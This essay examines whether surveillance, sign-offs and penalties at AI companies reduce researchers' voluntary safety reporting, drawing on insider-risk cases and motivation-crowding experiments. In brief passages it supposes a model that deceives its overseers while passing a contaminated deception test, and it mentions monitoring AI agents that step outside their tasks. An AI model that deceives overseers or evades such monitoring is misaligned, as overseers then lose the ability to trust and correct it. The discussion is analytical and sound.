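# Whether heavy monitoring of AI researchers weakens their own motivation to report safety problems

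## What AI companies monitor and why voluntary reports matter

Research staff at companies that develop advanced AI, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build, train and test models before the public sees them. They handle secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, and they are well placed to notice when a model misbehaves or a safety test does not measure what it should. Companies protect their secrets by recording what employees do on company systems, restricting access to rooms and files, and dismissing people for mishandling information. They also rely in good part on employees to report safety problems unprompted. Psychologists, economists and industrial safety researchers have long asked whether tight control makes people less willing to speak up, but few have been able to study the question inside an AI company.

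The question is whether surveillance, required approvals or threats of punishment lower the share of safety problems that research staff report voluntarily. If the share falls, the cause also matters. Staff may care less, be afraid, or have some other reason. A guarantee against retaliation may lead frightened researchers to start reporting again, but it does little to motivate those who have stopped caring.

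Suppose a researcher tests whether a new model deceives the people who oversee it, and the model passes. She then notices that some of the test questions were in its training data, so the pass may mean nothing. If she tells the evaluation team, she makes a *voluntary safety report*, which is a concern, error or near miss that an employee discloses even though no rule requires it. If she reports the problem because she does not want a deceptive model released, and would do so without reward or threat, she acts on *intrinsic safety motivation*.

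If the company now installs software that logs her messages and the files she opens, she may come to think of safety as the security department's business and care less about it. This is *crowding out*, a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by an outside control or incentive. She may instead take the software as a sign that the company believes its models are dangerous, and grow more watchful, which is *crowding in*. Or she may care as much as before but keep quiet, because the evidence is in a restricted folder and she fears that opening it will look like the start of a leak. Silence out of fear is a *chilling effect*. The broader term *hidden costs of control* covers any effort or goodwill the employer loses because people react badly to being controlled, such as the evenings she used to spend rerunning doubtful tests. The evaluation team can't tell crowding out from a chilling effect,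 because it receives no message in either case.

A team has *psychological safety* when its members share the belief that nobody will suffer for speaking up. A junior engineer on such a team can tell the team lead in a meeting that the lead's safety filter does not work. *Punitive framing* presents safety rules mainly as offences with penalties, as when a lab's guide to handling models opens with a list of grounds for dismissal. A *just culture* protects people from punishment for honest mistakes, but not for recklessness or concealment. A researcher who accidentally copies test data to the wrong server and reports it that afternoon would keep her job, but she would lose it if she did this knowingly and deleted the record. *Safety compliance* means following the required rules, such as running every required test before a release. *Safety participation* is voluntary safety work beyond those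 rules, such as writing a test that nobody asked for.

### The employers' case

Security departments monitor staff because of *insider risk*, the danger that an employee leaks, steals or sabotages, deliberately or by mistake. For example, an engineer might copy a model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves, to a personal drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model without having paid for its training, and can try to strip out its safeguards. The company cannot recall stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password, and punishing the thief does not recover them, so it has to prevent theft by people who have legitimate access.

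Foreign states have an obvious interest in such people. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that applicants with false identities had already targeted it and that it expected more, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Background checks don't protect against that, because someone who was honest when hired may face threats or offers two years later. Only continued observation might detect the change. American officials have voiced a similar worry about China, and Xataka On's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Is Reigniting an Old Concern* relays a Financial Times report that Google and OpenAI tightened recruitment in response.

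The labs also started with weak security. In June 2024 The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had found security at some leading labs so poor that thieves and spies could get at potentially dangerous models. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work, according to the Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The size and disorder of the code once gave some protection, but AI agents can now sift through that much material, so a single careless or disloyal account holder is more dangerous than a few years ago.

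In a test under Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, the security firm Cathedral attacked the third-party software that Anthropic uses for personnel, customer records and IT. Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about the most advanced models in under twelve hours, according to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article by the Chinese business site Huxiu about the recruitment of mole-hunters. Anthropic said that the test touched a limited set of systems and no weights or code. Because the attackers came from outside, the test supports limiting what any one account can open more than it supports monitoring employees.

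Employers now most readily cite the case of the recording device that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI personnel found the device on about 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who was not authorized to attend meetings there, near the room on several dates. OpenAI used its own models to identify the device and who had planted it, according to the company statement in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026). The company dismissed Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. Agents found a second, identical device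 in a bag he had left at the office.

Prosecutors say that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers responded to the claim that he was about to flee by saying that he had bought his family's tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his paternity leave there. Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks and that his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. On 24 November a judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," as quoted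 in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

OpenAI has said it saw no sign that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. But *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that a recorder apparently sat for about two days in a room where executives discussed unreleased research, and that researchers quickly concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employee access. That conclusion holds whether or not a government was behind the device.

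Hiring had begun to rise before the arrest. The most widely repeated figures come from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Reuters compiled them, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported them in mid-November. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to that point. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. Counterintelligence is a wider category than insider risk, so these figures don't show how many people at either company watch colleagues. According to Constantin, the Financial Times separately reported that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that do involve watching colleagues, but Constantin's account doesn't give a number. The jobs have also become more senior. In early 2024 OpenAI sought an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience for $140,000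 to $275,000. Its 2026 advert, as summarised by Huxiu, asks for eight years' experience and a government security clearance, and offers a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000.

### The controls on research staff in 2026

*Electronic monitoring* means using software or devices to record what employees do, such as logging every file a researcher opens. The job adverts name three kinds of software. SIEM software gathers security logs from across the company into one searchable store. DLP (data-loss prevention) software detects sensitive data leaving the company. UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics) software models each account's normal activity and flags sudden departures from it. If a researcher downloads several thousand files at two in the morning, the SIEM store records the download, the UEBA software flags it as unusual for her, the DLP software checks whether anything went to a private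 account, and an investigator decides whether to open a case.

Leak investigations and approvals belong on the list as well. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information, as Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, reported. A *mandatory sign-off* is a rule that work may not proceed until a named person or body approves it, as when a lab forbids a researcher to start a large training run before a safety committee has agreed. Apart from the dismissals, the controls on public record are these:

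| Control | Company and detail | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Log, data-loss and behaviour-analysis software | OpenAI and Anthropic: investigators must know how to use it | Job adverts, in Huxiu |
| Investigators' interviews with staff | OpenAI and Anthropic | Job adverts, in Huxiu |
| Office cameras | OpenAI | Criminal complaint, in US Department of Justice |
| Compartmented space | OpenAI: "tented spaces", turnstiles, separate zones for private and public meeting rooms. Meta: a lab building closed to other staff, where even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit | Financial Times, in Constantin |
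| Compartmented information | OpenAI: separate code repositories with strict access controls for much of its most sensitive work | Company statement, in AsiaOne |
| Vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic | Company statement, in Constantin |

This evidence is uneven. A job advert shows which skills an employer wants, but not how much the software records, about whom, or how long the company keeps the data. If a company is missing from a row, that means only that there is no public record of it using that control.

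Companies monitor AI agents separately and for a different purpose. After a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI began to monitor its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This monitoring is meant to catch models that step outside their tasks. But researchers now do much of their work by instructing agents, and a full record of an agent's session would include what the person typed, so logs kept to supervise the model can also serve as records of the employee. OpenAI has not announced that it uses them this way, but the recording-device case comes close to an example. AsiaOne reports that a court filing cites Alfozan's alleged queries to an AI tool for staff, about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia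 and about which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A researcher who asks an assistant whether a safety test is sound may likewise leave a record of her doubt before she has decided whether to raise it with anyone.

### What logs miss

Logs are good evidence of who opened which file and when, and they do not require anyone to speak up, but they are poor evidence of what people think about their work. If a model passes a badly designed test, the log records the pass but not the researcher's reason for distrusting it. Logs also capture little about near misses. Suppose an engineer is about to start a training run with a safeguard switched off, notices, and switches it back on. The log shows two changes to a setting a few minutes apart, and no alarm follows because nothing went wrong. Others learn that the safeguard is easy to leave off only if the engineer tells them. Pressure to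 cut corners may not be recorded at all, for example when a manager says in a corridor that the remaining tests can wait until after the launch.

Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about lax security practices before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, and staff took such warnings to top leaders and the board. They objected that too many people could see too much. Access logs would not have revealed this problem, because all of those people had permission. Some of the employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. In August 2026, the month before the recorder turned up, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security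 work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

These employees volunteered their concerns, and they wanted stricter controls. That counts against the simple view that conscientious researchers resent security and are silenced by it. Staff like these might see tighter access rules as proof that someone had listened to them.

### The reporting ratio

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of how open staff are about problems. A better measure is the *reporting ratio*, the number of problems reported divided by the number that occurred. For example, suppose staff at a lab report 40 of 50 incidents in one year. The next year the lab brings in new monitoring and doubles its experiments, and staff report 60 of 120 incidents. A manager who looked only at the number of reports, which rose by half, might conclude that staff had become more open. But the ratio fell from 80% to 50%, and the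 number of unreported incidents rose from 10 to 60. Reports increased only because the number of incidents more than doubled.

The share of incidents that staff report is hard to measure because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. In practice, a lab divides the number of reports by the number of incidents it knows about, and new monitoring changes that second number. Suppose that 120 incidents occurred in each year, but the lab's older software and its staff together found only 50 of them in the first. The true reporting rate then rose from 40 in 120 (33%) to 60 in 120 (50%), while the rate the lab calculated fell sharply. A before-and-after comparison is therefore worth little unless the lab searches for incidents equally hard in both periods. Doubts about a test's validity are even harder to count, because people can disagree about whether there was a problem at all.

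Monitoring can also lower the ratio even if researchers are just as willing to report problems. If an automated alert reaches the safety team minutes after a fault, a researcher who noticed the same fault no longer needs to report it. The fault then counts as unreported, even though the company knows about it, unless whoever compiles the figures excludes faults that software caught first.

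## How control could reduce reporting

A researcher who finds test questions in a model's training data must decide whether to tell the evaluation team. A new control could make her less willing to help, lower her opinion of her employer, or change what she expects to happen if she speaks up. Psychologists and economists have theories about each of these changes, and the theories differ on which controls do damage and to whom.

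### Autonomy and adopted values

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory from experiments in which paying people to do something interesting sometimes made them less interested in it. They hold that people need autonomy (a sense that their actions are their own), competence, and relatedness (connection with others). *Brick by Brick* (Ryan and Deci, 2019) lists surveillance and threats of punishment among the pressures that weaken intrinsic motivation, because people under pressure come to see the cause of their behaviour as outside themselves. Telling people they did something well, without pressuring them, can strengthen intrinsic motivation.

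A researcher may rerun doubtful tests because she wants to know whether a model is deceptive. If her company then installs software that logs her work, checking may start to feel like something the company makes her do. In that case, she would do the checks that the log will show and drop some of the others. She would also report fewer problems of every kind, including those that no software could detect.

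Ryan and Deci use "intrinsic motivation" only for doing something out of interest or enjoyment, and few people enjoy telling a colleague that his test is invalid. Wanting to prevent harm is closer to what they call identified or integrated motivation, in which a person willingly does something tedious because she accepts its purpose. Such motives last without outside support, whereas behaviour that depends on pressure is hard to sustain once the pressure stops. But people are slower to adopt an organisation's values when they feel controlled. A researcher who has cared about AI safety for ten years may therefore keep reporting problems under heavy monitoring, while a new recruit who has not yet adopted the lab's safety aims may never start.

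This does not mean that rules themselves are harmful. Ryan and Deci cite studies in which schoolchildren and young athletes did best with both clear structure and strong support for their autonomy.

### Controlling or supportive

The economist Bruno Frey extended the idea from payments to all outside interventions, including orders backed by penalties. According to *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), an intervention crowds out intrinsic motivation if people perceive it as controlling and crowds it in if they perceive it as supportive. A controlling intervention can hurt people's self-esteem as well as their autonomy. An employer who suddenly demands what a worker was already giving implies that nobody had noticed her effort, and takes away her chance to show that she cared.

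Their example of crowding in is a patient who kept failing to take her blood-pressure pills, despite her doctor's warnings and a couple of trips to the emergency room. She began to take them after a new doctor asked her what time of day would suit her best. A lab could similarly ask its evaluators which logs would help them work out why a test had failed.

Frey and Jegen put both directions into one formula. Let P be a worker's effort, E the strength of the intervention, V her benefit from effort and C its cost. The effect of control on the effort she chooses is

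dP*/dE = (V_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − V_PP)

The denominator is positive because each extra unit of effort adds less benefit and more cost than the one before. C_PE is how much control changes the cost of one more unit of effort. It is negative when monitoring raises the cost of shirking, so subtracting it raises effort. V_PE is how much control changes the benefit of one more unit, and it is negative when control crowds out the worker's own motivation. If V_PE is −2 and C_PE is −3, the numerator is +1, and effort rises even though the worker cares less. A lab that introduces monitoring could therefore receive more reports while losing its researchers' goodwill, and it might notice the loss only when the monitoring lapsed.

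Psychologists have argued for years over how often crowding out happens. Two reviews of the experiments in the mid-1990s concluded that it was "largely a myth". Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 97 experimental effects. According to Frey and Jegen, they found that material rewards reliably weakened people's interest in interesting tasks, and that the sceptics had included dull tasks, where participants had no interest to lose. The analysis is good evidence about rewards for interesting tasks, but much weaker evidence about surveillance of people who report problems out of duty.

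### What control reveals about the employer

Crowding out can also occur in people who do not care about autonomy. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) models an employer who knows something the worker does not, such as how able the worker is or how unpleasant the task will be. The employer chooses whether to offer a bonus, supervise the worker or leave her alone, and the worker infers from that choice what the employer believes.

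Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to a lab, and a supervisor costs 10 and rescues half of the projects that would otherwise fail. If the manager thinks a researcher has a 90% chance of success, leaving her alone yields 90 on average and supervising her yields 85 (95 minus the cost of 10). At a 60% chance, leaving her alone yields 60 and supervising her yields 70. Supervision is worthwhile only when the chance is below 80%. A researcher who suddenly gets a supervisor can therefore infer that her manager puts her chances below 80%, and she may stop trying. In the full model, the manager foresees this reaction and leaves some researchers alone whose chances are slightly below 80%, so a researcher who is supervised can infer that her manager's estimate is even lower.

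In this model, control crowds out motivation only if the employer has private information and is more inclined to control when that information is bad. Company-wide logging reveals little about what the company thinks of any researcher, because everyone gets the same software. Bénabou and Tirole make a similar point about pay, which is often the same for everyone with the same job description. A lab reveals much more if it starts monitoring only its evaluation team a month after that team criticised a launch. What researchers infer from monitoring can also increase their motivation, for example when a researcher takes close monitoring of her project as a sign that the AI model is dangerous.

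Bénabou and Tirole also consider threats that an employer can enforce only some of the time. They give the example of a teenager whose parents strictly forbid smoking. The ban deters him where they can catch him, but makes him more likely to smoke where they can't, because he infers from its strictness that smoking must be tempting. Likewise, a lab that threatens to punish concealment implies that people find reporting unpleasant. It may hear promptly about faults that its logs would have shown anyway, but hear fewer of the researchers' private doubts, which it has no other way to learn about.

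In the model, employers offer the strongest incentives where they expect the least effort, so someone comparing employers may blame the incentives for poor performance that was already there. Similarly, a lab may well monitor its staff more heavily because its reporting record is already bad.

### Conscience and penalties together

Economists usually assume that incentives and conscience affect behavior independently, so that their effects add up. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) tested this assumption against fifty experiments with more than 26,000 participants. They use "social preferences" to mean every motive for giving something up to help others, from altruism to the wish to be a decent person. Incentives crowd out social preferences when each weakens the other's effect (the two are then *substitutes*) and crowd them in when each strengthens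 the other's effect (*complements*).

Suppose that conscience alone would produce 10 reports a month at a lab, and that a penalty for concealment would add 5 if it left conscience unchanged, for a total of 15. If the lab receives 12, the penalty has weakened conscience (crowding out), even though reports have risen. If it receives 17, the penalty has strengthened conscience (crowding in). If it receives 8, which is fewer than conscience alone would produce, the lab would do better to drop the penalty. Crowding out was more common in the survey, but about three in ten of the experiments showed crowding in.

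Bowles and Polanía-Reyes trace crowding out to four mechanisms. An incentive may reveal something unfavorable about whoever imposed it, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, or frustrate a wish for autonomy, as Deci and Ryan hold. It may change what people learn to value over many years. Or it may make self-interest seem acceptable, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call moral disengagement. A researcher who thinks this way asks what the policy requires her to disclose rather than what her colleagues need to know. Moral disengagement fitted about half of the experiments, more than any other mechanism. But many experiments fitted more than one mechanism, and few were designed to distinguish between them.

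The survey includes an anecdote about professionals with a strong ethic of service. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days, and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as in the year before. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses. The following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Anger at the commissioner would explain this just as well as moral disengagement does, but either way, people who had once worked through injuries stopped doing so.

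In their model, the loss is larger for people who start with a stronger conscience, because someone who never cared has no motivation to crowd out. Several experiments found the same pattern. Monitoring everyone in a lab equally could therefore reduce reporting most among the people who used to report most. Penalties seem to do less harm, and sometimes strengthen conscience, when peers impose them, because people then feel ashamed of having let others down.

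Autonomy may matter less in these reactions than psychologists have supposed. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) adapted a game by Falk and Kosfeld so that either the employer or a neutral outsider could force a worker to provide a minimum of effort. Workers provided about the same effort whether the employer or the outsider imposed the minimum. When neither imposed it, workers provided more effort if the employer had made that decision, so they seem to have been rewarding trust. If researchers behave the same way, a lab can gain goodwill by forgoing a control it could have used, but not when a regulator makes the choice.

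### The reply from agency theory

Agency theory is the branch of economics about getting one person to act in another's interest. An employer gains when staff make an effort and loses when they shirk, but often cannot see which they are doing. Monitoring makes shirking riskier, so staff should do less of it. *Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) notes that the number of supervisors per employee rose in many developed countries between 1960 and 1995, which is hard to explain if control usually backfires.

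The same argument applies to concealment. An engineer who has switched off a safeguard by mistake would rather nobody knew. If the logs will probably expose her, and the company punishes concealment more severely than mistakes, she is better off reporting it first. In that case, better detection leads to reports that people would not have made out of conscience alone.

In Kessler and Leider's experiment, control left employers worse off only when workers already had a norm of high effort, the employer imposed the control one-sidedly, the control was too weak to compel much effort, and the worker did not use control when playing the employer. Few workplaces may meet all these conditions, but AI labs may be among them. Many of their researchers care about safety, management decides on the monitoring, and logging can record that a researcher opened a file but cannot compel her to say what worried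 her about it.

The agency argument is strongest for faults that leave evidence. A company can punish silence only if it can show that the employee knew of a problem and hid it, and it can rarely show that an employee had a doubt and kept quiet about it.

### An illustrative decision rule

*Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motives* treats the public quarrel over incentive pay as a disagreement about which assumptions belong in a single model of employer and worker. Reporting lends itself to the same treatment. The following rule is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated them for real researchers. A person reports a problem if

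m + (1−q)B + qS ≥ k + rL

- m is her intrinsic motivation to report, whatever else happens
- B is the value she places on averting the harm
- q is the chance that monitoring finds the problem anyway
- S is the penalty for concealment
- k is the effort of reporting
- r is the chance that someone uses the report against her
- L is the loss she would then suffer

A researcher's report averts harm only if monitoring would have missed the problem, so the benefit of averting it, B, counts in proportion to 1−q, where q is the probability that monitoring catches the problem. The penalty for staying silent, S, counts in proportion to q, because she faces it only if monitoring exposes her silence.

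Let B = 10, k = 3 and L = 50 throughout. Under light monitoring, with m = 4, S = 5, q = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the reasons to report total 4 + 9 + 0.5 = 13.5. The reasons to stay silent total 3 + 5 = 8, so she reports. The other rows use the same arithmetic.

| Situation | m | S | q | r | For reporting | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 8 | Reports |
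| Heavy monitoring, more fear | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 13 | Silent |
| Heavy monitoring, strong protection, low motivation | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 8.5 | 4 | Reports |
| Heavy monitoring, no motivation | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 8 | Silent |
| Very good detection, no penalty for silence | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 8 | Silent |

In the second row she stops reporting, although m has not changed, because monitoring has made her report both less necessary and more dangerous. Neither change alone would have silenced her. With only the better detection (q at 0.5, r still at 0.1), she would report by 11.5 to 8. With only the extra fear (r at 0.2, q still at 0.1), she would report by 13.5 to 13. In the third row she has lost most of her motivation but still reports because she is strongly protected against retaliation, so a healthy number of reports doesn't prove that morale is good.

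In three of the rows, the researcher does not report the problem, and a count of reports would not show whether fear, lost motivation or automatic detection was the deciding reason.

Under this rule, the agency argument holds when B is larger than S. If detection improves (q rises) and nothing else changes, people who mind the harm more than they fear the penalty have less reason to report, because they can leave the matter to the software. The case for reporting grows when S is larger than B, so better detection prompts more reports from people who mainly fear the penalty.

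The rule is crude because it separates m from B, though a person who stops caring would probably also value averting the harm less. It also treats m as independent of q and r, but every theory of crowding out predicts that some controls would lower m.

### Two tests

A lab could learn more about why reports fell by checking whether they stay low after monitoring ends, and whether they stay low when reporting is anonymous.

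Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate the removal test with their own diet. Both ate more pasta after moving to Italy. If they keep eating it after returning home, Italy changed their tastes and not only their behaviour. Several of the experiments they survey found lasting changes. In one game about contributing to a common fund, players who had played under a scheme of rewards and penalties gave 26% less after it ended than players who had never had it. In another, players contributed 20% less after a compulsory minimum was removed than before it was introduced. At Israeli day-care centres that fined parents for collecting children late, lateness doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

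They caution that such results generally have other possible explanations. At a lab, staff may stay afraid after the monitoring software is switched off, because they doubt that it is off or remember a colleague's dismissal. A researcher who learned from the monitoring that her employer distrusts her will still know that afterwards, even if her values have not changed. Companies also tend to end a control for a reason, such as a change of leadership, that may itself affect reporting. And the lab needs another way to count incidents, since it no longer has the software that found many of them.

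The removal test works best on small problems. In the illustration, a researcher whose m has fallen to 0 would report a serious problem again as soon as light monitoring returned, because 9.5 exceeds 8. Whether she reports a lesser problem, with B = 4, depends on her motivation. She reports it if m is still 4 (8.1 against 8) but stays silent if m is 0 (4.1 against 8).

Anonymity nearly removes the risk of being punished for reporting, so researchers whom monitoring had made afraid to report should start again. But anonymity also encourages researchers whom monitoring never affected, so a rise in reports after a lab adds an anonymous channel doesn't show that fear had been holding reports back. To test for fear, the lab needs an anonymous channel both before and after monitoring begins, and should check whether anonymous reports fell. If only signed reports fell, fear is the likely cause.

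However, anonymity removes some reasons to report as well as the fear of reporting. Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* that people do good deeds partly for their reputation, and nobody can credit an anonymous reporter. In one experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes survey, people shared less money with a stranger when a double-blind design hid their choices even from the experimenter. An anonymous reporter also cannot prove that she came forward, so a penalty for concealing a problem no longer gives her a reason to report it. Staff may also doubt that they would stay anonymous, because in an evaluation team of five, the details of a report may identify its author, and the logs show who opened the file.

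If these complications are small, the causes should produce different patterns:

| Cause of the fall | After monitoring ends | In an anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Reports recover | Reports hold up |
| Automatic detection replaces reports | Reports recover | Reports fall |
| Crowding out that lasts only as long as the control | Reports recover | Reports fall |
| Lasting crowding out | Reports stay low | Reports fall |

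Automatic detection and temporary crowding out produce the same pattern. A lab can tell them apart by looking only at reports of problems its software cannot detect, such as a test that may not be valid. Those reports should hold steady if staff are just leaving detectable faults to the software, and should fall if staff care less.

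## Experiments on control, trust and penalties

Comparisons between workplaces can mislead, because employers may tighten control where reporting is already poor. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning control at random, or by asking the same person what she would do with and without it. The best-known experiments are games in which one person decides how much money to give another, and they do not involve safety reports.

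### The transfer game

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired students anonymously. One student, the agent, started with 120 units of experimental money, and the other, the principal, started with nothing. The agent could give away as much as she liked, and each unit she gave was worth two to the principal. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the amount up to her or require her to give at least 10 units. Each agent stated how much she would give in each case, so the two amounts can be compared for the same person.

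A selfish agent gives nothing if she is free and 10 if she is not, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose the minimum. In fact agents gave 23.0 units on average when the principal left them free and only 17.5 when he controlled them. After doubling, a principal who controlled his agent received 35 units instead of 46. Other students played with a lower or a higher minimum:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer if free | Average transfer if controlled |
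|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Principals lost the most by imposing the weakest control, a minimum transfer of 5, because it extracted too little from selfish agents to offset the lost goodwill. Most of the agents who cut their transfers said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. Most principals set no minimum, perhaps because they expected this reaction.

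### Replications and the share of selfish people

A year later Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10. Some agents again gave less under control, but this time the loss did not outweigh the extra amount the minimum drew from the others, and most principals chose to control. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four more repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 participants from different groups of students. Hidden costs largely reappeared but were usually too small to make control much less effective.

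So the original finding that some people hold back when controlled is solid, and the finding that control makes the employer worse off on average is not. The two can come apart because the average depends on how many selfish people the principal might meet. A model in Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2015), in *Social Distance and Control Aversion*, makes this exact. In their version of the game the agent chooses an effort level from 1 to 10, and the principal can impose a minimum of 2 or 3. The payoffs are:

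| Effort | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent earns | 99 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 83 | 75 | 65 | 51 | 35 |
| Principal earns | 1 | 16 | 29 | 41 | 53 | 64 | 75 | 82 | 87 | 90 |

The agent chooses the effort e that gives her the highest value of

U = Π(e) + e × λ₀ × (1 + λ_c D + λ_m (f − 1))

- Π(e) is the money she earns
- f is the lowest effort the principal allows, which is 1 without control
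- D is 1 if the principal imposes a minimum and 0 if he does not
- λ₀ is the value she places on each unit of effort apart from money
- λ_c is the change in that value when there is any control at all
- λ_m is the further change for each step by which the minimum rises

Negative values of λ_c or λ_m mean crowding out, and positive values mean crowding in.

An agent with λ₀ = 7, λ_c = −0.5 and λ_m = 0 (invented numbers) values each extra level of effort at 7 when she is free. Going from level 5 to 6 costs her 6 and going from 6 to 7 would cost 8, so she stops at 6 and the principal earns 64. If he imposes a minimum of 3, each level is worth only 3.5 to her, so she stops at 4 and he earns 41. A selfish agent, with λ₀ = 0, chooses level 1 when free and level 3 when controlled, which raises the principal's earnings from 1 to 29. Control therefore loses him 23 on the conscientious agent but gains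 him 28 on the selfish one, so he earns more by imposing the minimum if more than about 45% of agents are selfish.

Experiments on two student populations on either side of that line would reach opposite conclusions about whether control backfires. A safety team made up mainly of people who chose the work because they worry about AI probably has a smaller share of selfish members than a typical student sample. If so, control would harm the team more than the replications suggest.

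### Imagined control and paid choices

The participants in the four repetitions also answered Kosfeld and Falk's questionnaire, which asked how motivated they would be in various imagined jobs with and without a controlling employer. Their answers resembled those in the original study, but their behaviour in the game did not. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tried to explain the mismatch by running the game with another 228 people, who each received the same flat fee whatever they chose. In this version, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

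A likely reason is that generosity costs nothing when the money is imaginary. Few people then picture themselves keeping all 120 units, so setting a minimum makes few people give more and can make many others give less. With real money, more people keep everything, so the results are more favorable to control.

Staff surveys about monitoring have the same weakness. A researcher who writes that logging would make her less willing to report problems may be comparing herself with an imaginary colleague who reports everything and never minds the lost time or the awkward conversations. Her answer is decent evidence that she resents the software, but a poor basis for estimating how many reports the lab would lose. Surveys could also understate the effect of fear, because it is easy to tick a box saying you would speak up regardless of the consequences.

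### Conditions that change the reaction

People seem to mind control less when they see a good reason for it. In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic (2011) predicted that agents would accept a minimum more readily if the principal did not aim it at them in particular, or if it protected something that already belonged to him. In their experiments, the hidden costs of control were lower in both cases. By this reasoning, a lab could restrict access to model weights without losing much goodwill, since the weights are its property and the restriction covers everyone. It would find it harder to justify searching the messages of one evaluator who had criticised a launch.

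People's beliefs about why they are being watched also matter. In *Surveillant Intentions and Intrinsic Motivation*, Enzle and Anderson (1993) watched participants work on an interesting task and gave them different reasons for the surveillance. Participants lost interest in the task if they thought the observer wanted to check their compliance or evaluate their performance, but not if they thought he was merely curious. This is closer to electronic monitoring than a minimum transfer is, because the observer only watched. But the experiment measured interest in an enjoyable activity, and people rarely report a colleague's mistake because they enjoy it.

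Bruno Frey argued that monitoring does more harm between people who know each other, because there is more goodwill to lose. Dickinson and Villeval (2008) tested this in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* by letting principals choose how likely they were to audit an agent's work on a real task. In one condition, participants were strangers and changed partners. In the other, they talked face to face beforehand and kept the same partner. According to Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, auditing raised effort on balance in both conditions, but only the agents who knew their principal showed any sign of crowding out. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer object that pairs who stay together also have reputations to protect, which might explain the difference.

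Their own experiment removed that problem. They drew students from a single pool and had some play in a laboratory, where they saw one another on arrival, and others over the internet. Nobody met the same partner twice. Laboratory players gave more when they were not controlled and reacted more strongly against control, and this difference persisted as players gained experience. Control still raised principals' earnings on average in both settings. Principals did not anticipate the difference and chose the strictest control most of the time in both settings. This suggests that a team lead at an AI company who reads his researchers' logs may lose more goodwill than a distant security department would, though he may not expect to.

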